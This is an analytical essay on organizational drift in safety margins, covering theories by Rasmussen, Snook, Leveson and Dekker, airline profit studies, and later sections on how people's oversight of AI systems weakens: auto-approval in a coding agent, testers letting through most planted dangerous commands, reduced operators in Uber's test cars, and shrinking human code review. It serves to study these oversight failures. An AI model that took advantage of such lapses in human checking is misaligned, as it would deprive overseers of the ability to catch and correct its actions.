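If the organization reviews its safety every 24 months, the workplace will have lost 12 units by the time of the review and will be 2 units past the safety boundary. Even if the reviewers do everything correctly, they will be four months too late to catch the problem before the workplace crosses that boundary.

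Finding the problem does not restore the margin, so the time to put it right also counts. If *T* is the interval between reviews and *L* is the time from a review to a working remedy, the organization needs

*T* + *L* < 20 months.

If a remedy takes three months, reviews must be less than 17 months apart. At an 18-month review, 1 unit of margin would be left, but by the time the remedy took effect in month 21, the workplace would be half a unit past the boundary. At a 12-month review, 4 units would be left, and 2.5 would remain when the remedy took effect.

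The calculation assumes that the drift begins immediately after a review. If reviews are 24 months apart and the drift is equally likely to begin at any time, the chance of waiting more than 20 months for the next review is 4 in 24, or about 17%. The remedy takes three months, so any wait above 17 months is too long, and the chance of that is 7 in 24, or about 29%. Reviews every two years would therefore usually catch this drift in time, but they would miss it often enough to matter.

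Random variation makes even the 12-month interval less safe. In the earlier version of this example, about one workplace in six crossed the boundary within the first year. A prescriptive rule would come too late to help. If regulators began writing one on the day the drift started and took six years, they would finish 52 months after the margin had gone.

The obvious solution, more frequent reviews, costs money every year and may find nothing most of the time, so the reviews are themselves subject to cost pressure. A change, such as a new laboratory or a larger workload, could trigger a review before the next scheduled date. But someone has to recognize that the change is relevant to safety, and a town that switches laboratories may treat the switch as only a billing change.

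### Where the two theories part

Snook explains how a gap between rules and practice grows and why it can stay hidden. In his theory, the danger becomes visible when separate units suddenly need each other, so an investigator has reason to worry about units that rarely work together, even if each has an excellent record. With the idea of asynchronous evolution alone, an investigator can identify a mismatch but cannot explain why people left it there, or predict which way practice will move next or how soon an accident might follow.

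Leveson's account, however, applies to a much wider range of cases. Snook's stages explain little about Ariane 5's software, which had no local practice that could drift, or Ontario's laboratory system, which ministers changed openly through official decisions. Asynchronous evolution also applies when the written rule has changed but the work has not, as happened with the 1994 guideline and Walkerton's well.

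The concept is so broad that an investigator can find asynchronous evolution almost anywhere in hindsight, because before any accident some things have changed and others have not. The claim is informative only if the investigator can say which adjustment was necessary and why people could have known this beforehand. The missing notification rule meets that test because of the health minister's 1997 letter. Snook's theory has a similar weakness, because it is much easier to recognize that two units were tightly coupled after an accident.

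The theories can also point to different remedies. Snook warned that organizations often respond to a disaster by writing tighter rules for the worst case. If the units then go back to working mostly apart, the new rules fit their daily tasks even less well than the old ones, and practice can drift further from them. Another page of instructions for the helicopter crews might have gone unfollowed, as the instruction on the identification code had. Walkerton's residents, though, did need one more rule, a legal duty on the laboratory to telephone the medical officer of health. The laboratory would have had to call only when a sample was bad, and each call would have taken a few minutes.

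## How strong the evidence for organizational drift is

We know about Flight 261's worn nut, the O-ring waivers and Walkerton's false chlorine readings because people died and investigators then went through the records. Organizations that avoid disaster seldom get such scrutiny, so it is unclear how far these cases generalize.

One well-documented case is enough to show that drift occurs. To show that organizations under pressure usually drift, researchers would also need to study organizations that stayed safe. Showing that drift causes most major accidents would require even more evidence, because many organizations that drifted might have had their accidents anyway.

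### Starting from the accident

In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues compared the investigations of twelve disasters in different industries and found significant similarities in their organizational and cultural precursors. How strongly this suggests that the precursors contribute to accidents depends on how common they are in other organizations. Suppose that all twelve organizations had been under cost pressure. If 90% of organizations in these industries are under cost pressure, the chance of finding it in all twelve would be 28% even if it had no effect on accidents. If only half are, the chance would be about 0.02%. Studying the twelve disasters alone cannot show how common cost pressure is, just as NASA's managers could not see the effect of cold while they compared only flights with damaged O-rings.

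Looking back from an accident can also make chance look like a trend. Suppose 1,000 workplaces each make ten changes to how they work. Each change is equally likely to add or remove one unit of safety margin, and a workplace has an accident if at least eight of its changes remove margin. On average, about 55 of the 1,000 will have an accident. An investigator who read only the files from those 55 would find that an average of about 8.2 of the ten changes had reduced the margin. This resembles the systematic migration Rasmussen saw in his court reports, even though no gradient was acting on these workplaces.

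Suppose there is a gradient, so that 60% of changes remove margin. About 167 workplaces will have an accident, three times as many as before, but their files will record an average of 8.3 margin-removing changes out of ten, almost the same as without a gradient. The investigator could see the difference only by looking at all 1,000 workplaces, where the average rises from five to six.

Studying normal operations is the obvious remedy, but it is harder. *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience* (Grotan, 2011) takes up safety researcher Jean-Christophe Le Coze's point that without an accident, the clues are fuzzier and may be missing altogether. Grotan calls practical drift and normalization of deviance "powerful metaphors" for understanding organizational failure. A good metaphor can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't establish how likely they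 are to find anything there.

### What could count against the theory

People often learn where the safety boundary is by crossing it. Engineers can calculate roughly when a worn nut will fail, but before the April 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq, nobody could have said how many lapsed radio procedures were too many.

An accident shows that a system ran out of safety margin, but not that the margin used to be larger. For example, the Boeing 787's batteries never had the margin engineers thought they had, and Walkerton's well had been vulnerable since 1978. To demonstrate drift, a researcher also needs evidence of the earlier margin, such as the dated maintenance intervals for Flight 261.

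A second problem is that people can define drift so broadly that no evidence could refute it. Abraha and Liyanage, in *Human and Organizational Factors Contribution to the Occurrence of Major Accidents*, write that in a volatile environment "every organization goes through a drifting process". A supporter of this view can use drift to explain any accident, and can explain the absence of accidents by saying that the organization has not drifted far enough yet or that a safety campaign is holding it back.

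Dekker's definition is better because it requires movement toward the edge of safe operation, but a researcher still has to measure that movement. A longer inspection interval may be drift or a sound decision based on good wear data, and the same doubt arises when AI companies rewrite their safety policies. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which margin they expect to shrink and over what period.

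### Hopkins's defence of hindsight

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) argues that Leveson and Dekker, two of the main writers on drift, misrepresent the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. The model, which Dekker criticizes, depicts holes in layers of defence. Hopkins does not attack the idea of drift, and he finds nothing wrong with Leveson's own method, which he considers very similar to Reason's.

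Leveson describes Reason's model as a reinvention of the domino theory that H.W. Heinrich published in 1931. Hopkins replies that the fall of the first domino in a row is sufficient to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model, if one defence fails, the next will normally stop the accident. Each failure is therefore necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins calls these "but-for" causes, because but for any one of them the accident would not have happened. He also rejects Leveson's claim that Reason overlooked causes created years earlier, since Reason's "latent conditions" can lie dormant for a long time.

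This answers much of Leveson's criticism, but not Dekker's complaint that the model leaves out how the holes grew. A latent condition may have existed for years without getting worse, so an analyst still needs something like drift to explain why a defence that worked in one decade had disappeared by the next.

The dispute about hindsight matters more for the evidence. Dekker questions the value of retrospective analysis because the past cannot entirely determine the future. Hopkins answers that preventing accidents does not require predicting them. An airline that learns a crash would not have happened if a screw had been properly greased can improve its greasing without knowing when the next crash would have come. Hopkins accepts that hindsight biases people when they use it to assign blame, but he thinks it is a virtue when they use it to learn.

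Dekker is in an awkward position because his own account of Flight 261 is a retrospective analysis, and his theory would lose much of its support if such analyses had little value. Hopkins points out that every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes and that investigators sensibly concentrate on those somebody can control. These causes are useful for choosing precautions, but they can't be used to work out how often the same conditions exist without an accident, so Hopkins's argument does not support the theory's more general claims.

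### What 33 studies contain

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, looked for research on Vaughan's concept beyond the Space Shuttle. In February 2021 they searched four databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and similar phrases, and found 147 papers. They kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy and process industries, and ten about industry in general or other fields such as aviation, rail and firefighting.

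Their list includes a short description of each study's evidence, from which one can group the studies as follows:

| Main basis of the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | 13 |
| Accidents, incidents, malpractice claims or industrial case studies | 14 |
| Interviews, focus groups or observation | 4 |
| Review of other literature | 2 |

(Sedlar and colleagues break the studies down differently, into 21 that used secondary data and 13 others, which add up to 34.) One of the four interview studies also drew on accident reports, so even these do not all avoid the problem of starting from an accident.

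The researchers sorted what the papers said into seven themes: risk normalization, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and responses to early warnings. They linked these in a loop in which people get away with a shortcut, come to see less risk in it, and take it again. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalization came up in eight of the nine energy and process papers but only three of the healthcare ones. These figures reflect how often authors discussed a theme, which may differ a lot from how often it affects work.

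One person did all the coding, and the team did not grade the quality of the studies because most were conceptual. They call their model "preliminary and untested". The search would probably also miss a study that tracked hand washing in a hospital for five years and found it steady, because the researcher would have no reason to use the search phrase "normalization of deviance". In 2014, Bisbey noted a lack of empirical work on practical drift as well.

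The papers about ordinary work are the most useful here. According to Sedlar and colleagues, Naweed, Rainbird and Dance observed and interviewed rail staff in a study with 28 participants and found that drivers had changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. On some journeys, drivers routinely ran under cautionary signals the whole way. This is direct evidence of normal practice, but such a study has to rely partly on memory of how drivers behaved in the past.

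Paletz and colleagues interviewed 28 people in aviation and heard from experienced pilots who had become used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than less experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots may also have been better at flying in storms, so their risk-taking does not prove that they had smaller safety margins.

The review also describes a 2013 study in which Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and two colleagues counted the anomalies reported on Shuttle missions. Reports declined before both *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and the researchers thought this was because NASA had got used to the anomalies, not because it had fixed them. The history of the foam supports their explanation. Foam had broken off on at least 30 missions, and NASA downgraded foam loss from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item" months before it destroyed *Columbia*. But reports would also fall if engineers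 were fixing faults, so the totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, including years without accidents, rather than starting from accidents. She examined whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, as they might if financial pressure led them to spend less on maintenance, training or newer aircraft.

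She measured profitability by *operating margin*, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Her model gives the expected number of accidents as

accidents = departures × e^(*b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and conditions that affected every airline in a given year. A negative *b* means more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. Rose estimated *b* at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

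To test whether good managers simply achieve both profits and safety, Rose compared each airline only with its own record over time. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. The table gives her results as percentages, with 95% ranges calculated from her standard errors. The first row also uses differences between airlines, while the other three compare each airline only with itself.

| Airlines | Accident rate when last year's operating margin is 7.6 points higher | 95% range |
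|---|---|---|
| All | 7% lower | 14% lower to 1% higher |
| Small | 19% lower | 30% to 7% lower |
| Medium | 13% lower | 21% to 4% lower |
| Large | 5% lower | 13% lower to 3% higher |

The relationship seems strongest for small airlines, but the ranges overlap, so the real difference between the groups may be smaller than it appears. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had less freedom to vary their safety spending, partly because the FAA may have supervised them more tightly.

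Incidents that fell short of accidents were far more common, so Rose also examined those for 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each additional percentage point of operating margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but at large airlines higher profits were associated with more reports. She warns that differences in airlines' willingness to report incidents may have affected these results.

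This is good evidence for one part of Rasmussen's model, the cost gradient. But Rose had no data on the working practices that connect profits to safety, so she could not observe drift itself. She used the previous year's profits and could not separate the effects of earlier years, so a slow loss of margin over a decade would be hard to detect. Her results also imply that safety improves again when profits recover, which fits a pressure that comes and goes better than a one-way decline.

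In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This suggests that lower profits don't always mean more pressure and more danger, and that the temptation to economize may be greatest when a target is within reach.

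### Industries and organizations that stayed safe

After the United States stopped regulating airline competition in 1978, many people worried that the industry's good safety record had depended on the old economic rules, a fear that Rose discusses in a related paper. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had "had a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

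Rose found no increase in accident risk after deregulation in data up to 1986. In a version of her model that assumes a steady trend, the accident rate fell by about 7% a year from 1957 to 1986. A drop of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin would have offset about one year of that decline.

She attributes much of the long-term improvement to technology. In terms of Rasmussen's model, engineers can move the safety boundary outward faster than cost pressure moves the work toward it. Individual airlines may still drift in an improving industry, and Flight 261 crashed long after these gains. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that competition normally pushes a whole industry toward accidents. Savage argues that market failures leave mainstream airlines differing little in safety, so competition may also affect safety less than it affects fares.

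High-reliability organizations are the other main counterexample. According to *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents may be impossible to prevent in some hazardous industries. He thought the parts of these systems interact in too many ways and leave people too little slack. Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick replied that organizations can learn to do difficult, dangerous work reliably. Roberts pointed to culture, redundancy, continuous training and organizational design.

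These organizations are evidence against the idea that drift is inevitable, but researchers chose them for their good records, which is the same selection problem in reverse. A good record may be partly luck, as with the Shuttle's 24 safe flights. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, finds problems with both sides of this debate and says that Perrow's theory fails to explain any real accident.

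Rasmussen's theory allows that organizations can stay safe through constant safety campaigns. But if a safe record counts as proof of a strong campaign and an accident as proof of a weak one, the theory can explain either outcome. To test the theory, someone would have to measure the campaign's strength before the outcome is known.

Lyneis and Madnick say that surveys of what employees think about safety at work help explain why some organizations are safer than others, but not why a safety culture may erode over time. They explored that question with a simulation, which, like Morrison and Wears's, supplies no new observations.

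### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence that drift occurs is strong. Alaska Airlines recorded its maintenance intervals, and NASA its O-ring decisions, before the accidents, so hindsight did not create the sequence of changes, though it may have influenced how people later explained them.

The claim that drift is the usual course has much less support. Rose's results make the pressure plausible, and the rail study suggests that people can adapt to it without an accident drawing attention to them. But neither measures how often organizations lose safety margin overall, and the long improvement in aviation safety suggests otherwise.

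The claim that drift causes most major accidents is the least secure. Suppose that 60% of organizations drift and that drifting doubles their chance of a major accident. If each of the others has one unit of risk, 100 organizations have 160 units in total, and 120 of those, or 75%, belong to the organizations that drifted. But those organizations would have had 60 units even without drifting, so drift caused only the other 60. In general, if *q* is the share of organizations that drift and *R* is how many times drifting multiplies the risk, then

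share of accidents caused by drift = *q* × (*R* − 1) / (1 + *q* × (*R* − 1)).

In this example, drift causes 37.5% of accidents, but investigators would find it before 75% of them. With the same 60% of organizations drifting, drift would have to multiply the risk by more than about 2.7 to cause most accidents. None of the studies discussed here estimates *q* or *R*. Leveson's observation that most accidents follow changes in operating assumptions would not establish that drift causes most accidents either, because it also covers planned and sudden changes.

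### What a prospective test would have to measure

A researcher who chose organizations in advance and waited for accidents would probably wait too long. At about three accidents per million departures, the average for the airlines Rose studied in the early 1980s, an airline with 100,000 departures a year would have only one or two accidents in five years. Measuring the safety margin directly would be more practical.

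The maintenance of Flight 261 illustrates how this could work. In 1985, a researcher could have selected several airlines, regardless of their safety records, and noted the nut's wear limit and expected rate of wear. Mechanics would have had to record every measurement, including those within limits, and someone independent of the airline would have had to check a sample. The researcher would also have needed the greasing intervals, the hours flown, and some measure of cost and workload. The researcher could then have seen whether the margin shrank, whether it shrank faster under pressure, and whether better greasing made up for longer inspection intervals.

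Few organizations have a safety margin as easy to measure as the wear on a nut. Lofquist studied Avinor, Norway's air navigation provider, for three years during a deliberate reorganization and proposed using operational staff's perceptions of changes in safety as leading indicators. Such a study can detect a change without waiting for an accident. But perceptions are weak evidence of the margin if drift works as Vaughan described, because people who have come to accept a risk will not report that safety has declined. The researcher would need to compare their answers with tests of what the defences can do, such as an unannounced drill.

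A prospective test should also count the changes that restore margin. The earlier example with 1,000 workplaces compared two cases, in which 50% or 60% of changes removed margin. If the changes were independent, a researcher would need to record about 200 of them, perhaps ten at each of 20 workplaces, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 60% tendency at the usual 5% significance level. Changes of different sizes would need different weights, because one cancelled inspection could outweigh several small improvements. If gains and losses were about equal in organizations under heavy cost pressure, that would be strong evidence against the claim that such organizations usually drift.

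## People who use and supervise an unchanged AI system

Researchers have begun to measure how people's supervision of AI systems changes over time, which is one of the things a prospective test of drift would need. Most of the records they use come from ordinary work in which no accident occurred, so these records avoid the selection problem in Rasmussen's court reports.

The safeguards around an AI system can weaken even if the system stays the same. People may check its output less often, lose the skill to check it, or have less time to review each item. They may also start using it for purposes nobody approved.

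### Three small steps in the hospital

In the invented hospital, the AI tool misses 10 of every 100 urgent scans. The human reader at first catches 80% of those 10, and the approved limit is 3 urgent scans per 100 missed by both. Suppose the reader's catch rate falls by four percentage points a year.

| Reader's catch rate | Urgent scans missed per 100 | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
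| 76% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 72% | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 68% | 3.2 | None (0.2 over the limit) |

The third step is no bigger than the first two, but it takes the hospital over the limit. A manager who compared each year only with the year before would see the same small decline three times.

The steps could also have different causes. The reader might stop taking a second look at normal-seeming scans in the first year, get out of practice in the second, and be given more scans to read in the third. An investigator would probably blame the heavier workload, although it caused only a third of the decline.

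If the hospital starts missing more urgent scans, its engineers can check whether the tool is responsible. They first run the original test scans again, and a different score means that somebody has changed the model or the software around it. If the score is the same, they try the tool on recent scans that specialists have already read. A worse result there means that the incoming scans have changed, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner. If the tool does as well as ever on both sets, the engineers should look at the people who check it. (More than one of these things can go wrong at once.)

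### Why people check less

A good AI tool makes the checker's job duller. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 scans are urgent. Without the tool, about one in 20 scans the checker reads is urgent. If the tool picks out 45 of the urgent scans and raises no false alarms, only 5 of the 955 left for the checker are urgent, or one in 191. Skipping the check on any one of these scans saves time and almost never does harm, so the checker's experience suggests that the check is unnecessary.

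Programmers who use AI agents are in a similar position. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often new and experienced users did this. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

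But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be safer than approving every step out of habit, provided they are watching and can still stop or undo the action. Some interruptions may also have nothing to do with danger, since people interrupt an agent when it is slow or has misunderstood them.

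Some of the rise in automatic approval may have causes other than declining care. Anthropic pointed out that everybody started with manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people giving the agent the level of independence they prefer. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Later figures raise doubts about how useful manual approval was. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Users were more willing to reject proposals on larger questions, turning down 39% of the agent's plans.

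The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who saw it late may have differed in other ways. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in manual approval looking weak.

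Even so, the low initial detection rate matters more than its later decline. Testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even before they tired. A company relying on human approval as a safeguard would have lacked most of that protection from the first day, much as the Boeing 787's batteries never had their estimated safety margin.

Other figures from the same company show a change over time. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is close to Snook's practical drift, because each rule suits one programmer's work while the official default stays the same.

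### From two operators to one in Uber's test cars

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber had originally put two operators in each car but switched to one in October 2017, five months before the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

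The NTSB found that the operator was the main protection in an emergency. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they programmed the car not to brake for one second after detecting an emergency, and it didn't alert the operator when that second began. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone.

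An attentive operator might have prevented the collision. When the car was 243 feet away, it was travelling at about 45 mph. At the braking rate investigators thought possible on that road, it needed about 73 feet to stop, plus about 99 feet if the operator took a second and a half to react. She would therefore have had to see the woman in the dark from at least about 170 feet away.

The second operator might have helped by watching the road. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently of each other, the road goes unwatched about 12% of the time, compared with 34% for one person. But the second operator may have had other duties, and two people on a dull route could both lose interest.

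A colleague in the car could also have seen the phone. Uber prohibited using one while driving and had encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, so removing the second person removed an everyday check on the first. Uber still had a policy of spot-checking camera footage, but it could not give investigators any records of when it had checked for phone use. This is another case of asynchronous evolution, because Uber reduced staffing, which made supervision more important, without strengthening that supervision.

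Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber's records for the previous year and a half listed 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. This record was weak evidence of whether operators were paying attention, because most trips with an inattentive operator would also have ended safely.

In its official summary, the NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with its failure to address *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The human-factors specialist Marc Green objects to blaming the operator, arguing in *Death By Uber 4* that 72 routine trips along the route made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" may be too strong, but Uber could have foreseen the problem without knowing which operator would have it.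 Dobbe makes the same point about AI generally, following Leveson's view that reducing operator error means changing the operator's working environment.

Uber was still developing its software, so this was not an unchanged system with a well-verified safety margin. The faults in detection and braking also existed whether the car carried one operator or two. But removing the second operator weakened the protection against those faults, and retesting the software would not have revealed that loss of protection.

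### Losing the skill to check

Losing a skill is harder to correct than losing attention, because a person cannot recover the skill at the moment it is needed. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

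Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. As part of a randomized trial, the tool was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
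|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The first row suggests that the AI may have been making up for a decline that its introduction had caused, although the difference between the first and last rows was not statistically significant. Someone who compared only the last two rows would miss this decline and conclude that the AI helped.

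If the share of patients with adenomas stayed the same, the doctors were finding about a fifth fewer of those patients. A similar fall would lower the hypothetical scan reader's detection rate from 80% to about 63%, and the hospital would miss 3.7 urgent scans in 100. This only illustrates the effect of such a loss, because finding growths in a live examination is a different task from rereading scans that a tool has passed.

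There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 afterwards, mainly because Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022. Clinics used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, who had symptoms or other reasons for an examination. Those patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

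The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors worked faster in the second period, that could have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill. The study also had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection fell everywhere that winter.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that a general change over time is unlikely to explain the result, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. But that also makes it less likely that AI damaged their skills in so short a time. A change in attention seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. This affects the remedy, because a doctor who has stopped concentrating may need a reminder rather than the practice that a lost skill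 requires.

The effect on patients is also uncertain. The average number of *advanced* adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination was almost identical before and after. These growths were rare in both periods, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

### More work for each reviewer

Reviewers can be skilled and attentive and still run out of time. Suppose the hospital's reader has six hours for 120 scans, or three minutes each, and that each extra minute gives the same chance of spotting a problem that is still unnoticed. If *t* is the number of minutes per scan, then

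share of the tool's misses that the reader also misses = 0.2^(*t*/3).

At three minutes per scan, the reader misses 20%, as before. If managers double the number of scans, the reader has a minute and a half for each and misses about 45%, so 4.5 urgent scans in 100 go unnoticed. The hospital reaches its limit at about 2.25 minutes per scan, or 160 scans a shift, so it can add about a third to the reader's workload before it has no margin left.

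*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines reviewers under this kind of pressure at a software company. The company's programmers submit each code change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before the programmer merges it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

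The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
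| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests.

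Yet the code did not obviously get worse. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. Perhaps the automated reviews caught the problems that people would have caught, or human reviewers had never prevented many reverts.

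The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But programmers revert only the faults they notice and decide to undo, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss other defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company's target was similarly incomplete, since a count of merged pull requests measured the extra output but not the loss of human review.

He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more comments. The researchers did not measure how many minutes reviewers spent on each change, so the extra time may have been mostly waiting, but these results do not fit a simple account in which people approve AI-written code with little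 scrutiny.

The AI also changed during the study. Its makers released three new models, and better models might justify somewhat less human review. Late in the period, the company also openly decided to let some code through with automated approval, rather than gradually slipping into the practice. The study covers one unusually enthusiastic company, so other companies may see smaller changes.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review, and this share held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for it.

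People who ran fleets of AI agents had the lowest review rate, below 30%. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, this group's rate was about 50%, which was already lower than other people's.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 89% of the roughly 1,200 who answered a question about AI-written review comments said they check whether the comments are valid. That is encouraging if they check well. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so it would be useful to measure how many invalid comments developers actually catch. The survey also found no sign that using AI for review relieves developers who are struggling with the volume of code.

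### Use beyond the approved purpose

People often extend a tool to new tasks because it has worked well on the old ones. In 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. Dobbe cites the official finding that Autopilot's design let the driver use it in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance. Autopilot was not designed to recognize a truck crossing its path. Safe operation therefore assumed that drivers would follow the guidance, and the car did little to enforce it.

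Organizations can also rely on a system's good record in a new use where that record no longer applies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner because it had worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. No AI was involved, but a hospital could make the same mistake by citing an AI scan reader's record with adults as evidence that it is safe for children.

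New users can weaken a safeguard too. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Even if they can, reading a permission request carefully provides little more protection than approving it unread when the user doesn't know what the command does.

People may also apply the evidence too broadly. Anthropic's tests of its automated check covered Claude Code, but in October 2026 the company announced that it would make the check the default in most of its Claude apps. It said it had used the findings to strengthen the check across its products. Results from programmers' commands may still not hold when someone asks an agent to manage email or files.

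These examples show how use can spread, but not how often it spreads or causes harm. An engineer might also mistake the problem for altered input data, since the tool receives cases unlike those in its tests. But here somebody chose to send those cases, so the organization can reverse that choice, or test the new use first, without changing the model.

The safety of an extension also depends on how much margin earlier changes have left. Suppose the hospital starts using its tool on children's scans, and the tool misses 12 urgent ones in 100 instead of 10. A reader who catches 80% of those leaves 2.4 unnoticed, within the limit of 3. After two years of small declines, the reader catches only 72% and leaves about 3.4, which is over the limit.

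## Safety rules at AI developers and their regulators

A hospital that closely monitors its AI tool for reading scans still depends on decisions its staff never see. The developer chose the tests the tool had to pass, and a regulator may have decided how far to trust the results. If either becomes less strict, every hospital that relies on it loses some protection at the same time.

The stakes are highest at the companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a policy describing which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without extra safeguards. Both companies adopted their policies voluntarily and can rewrite them.

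### Four mechanisms and the Boeing 737 MAX

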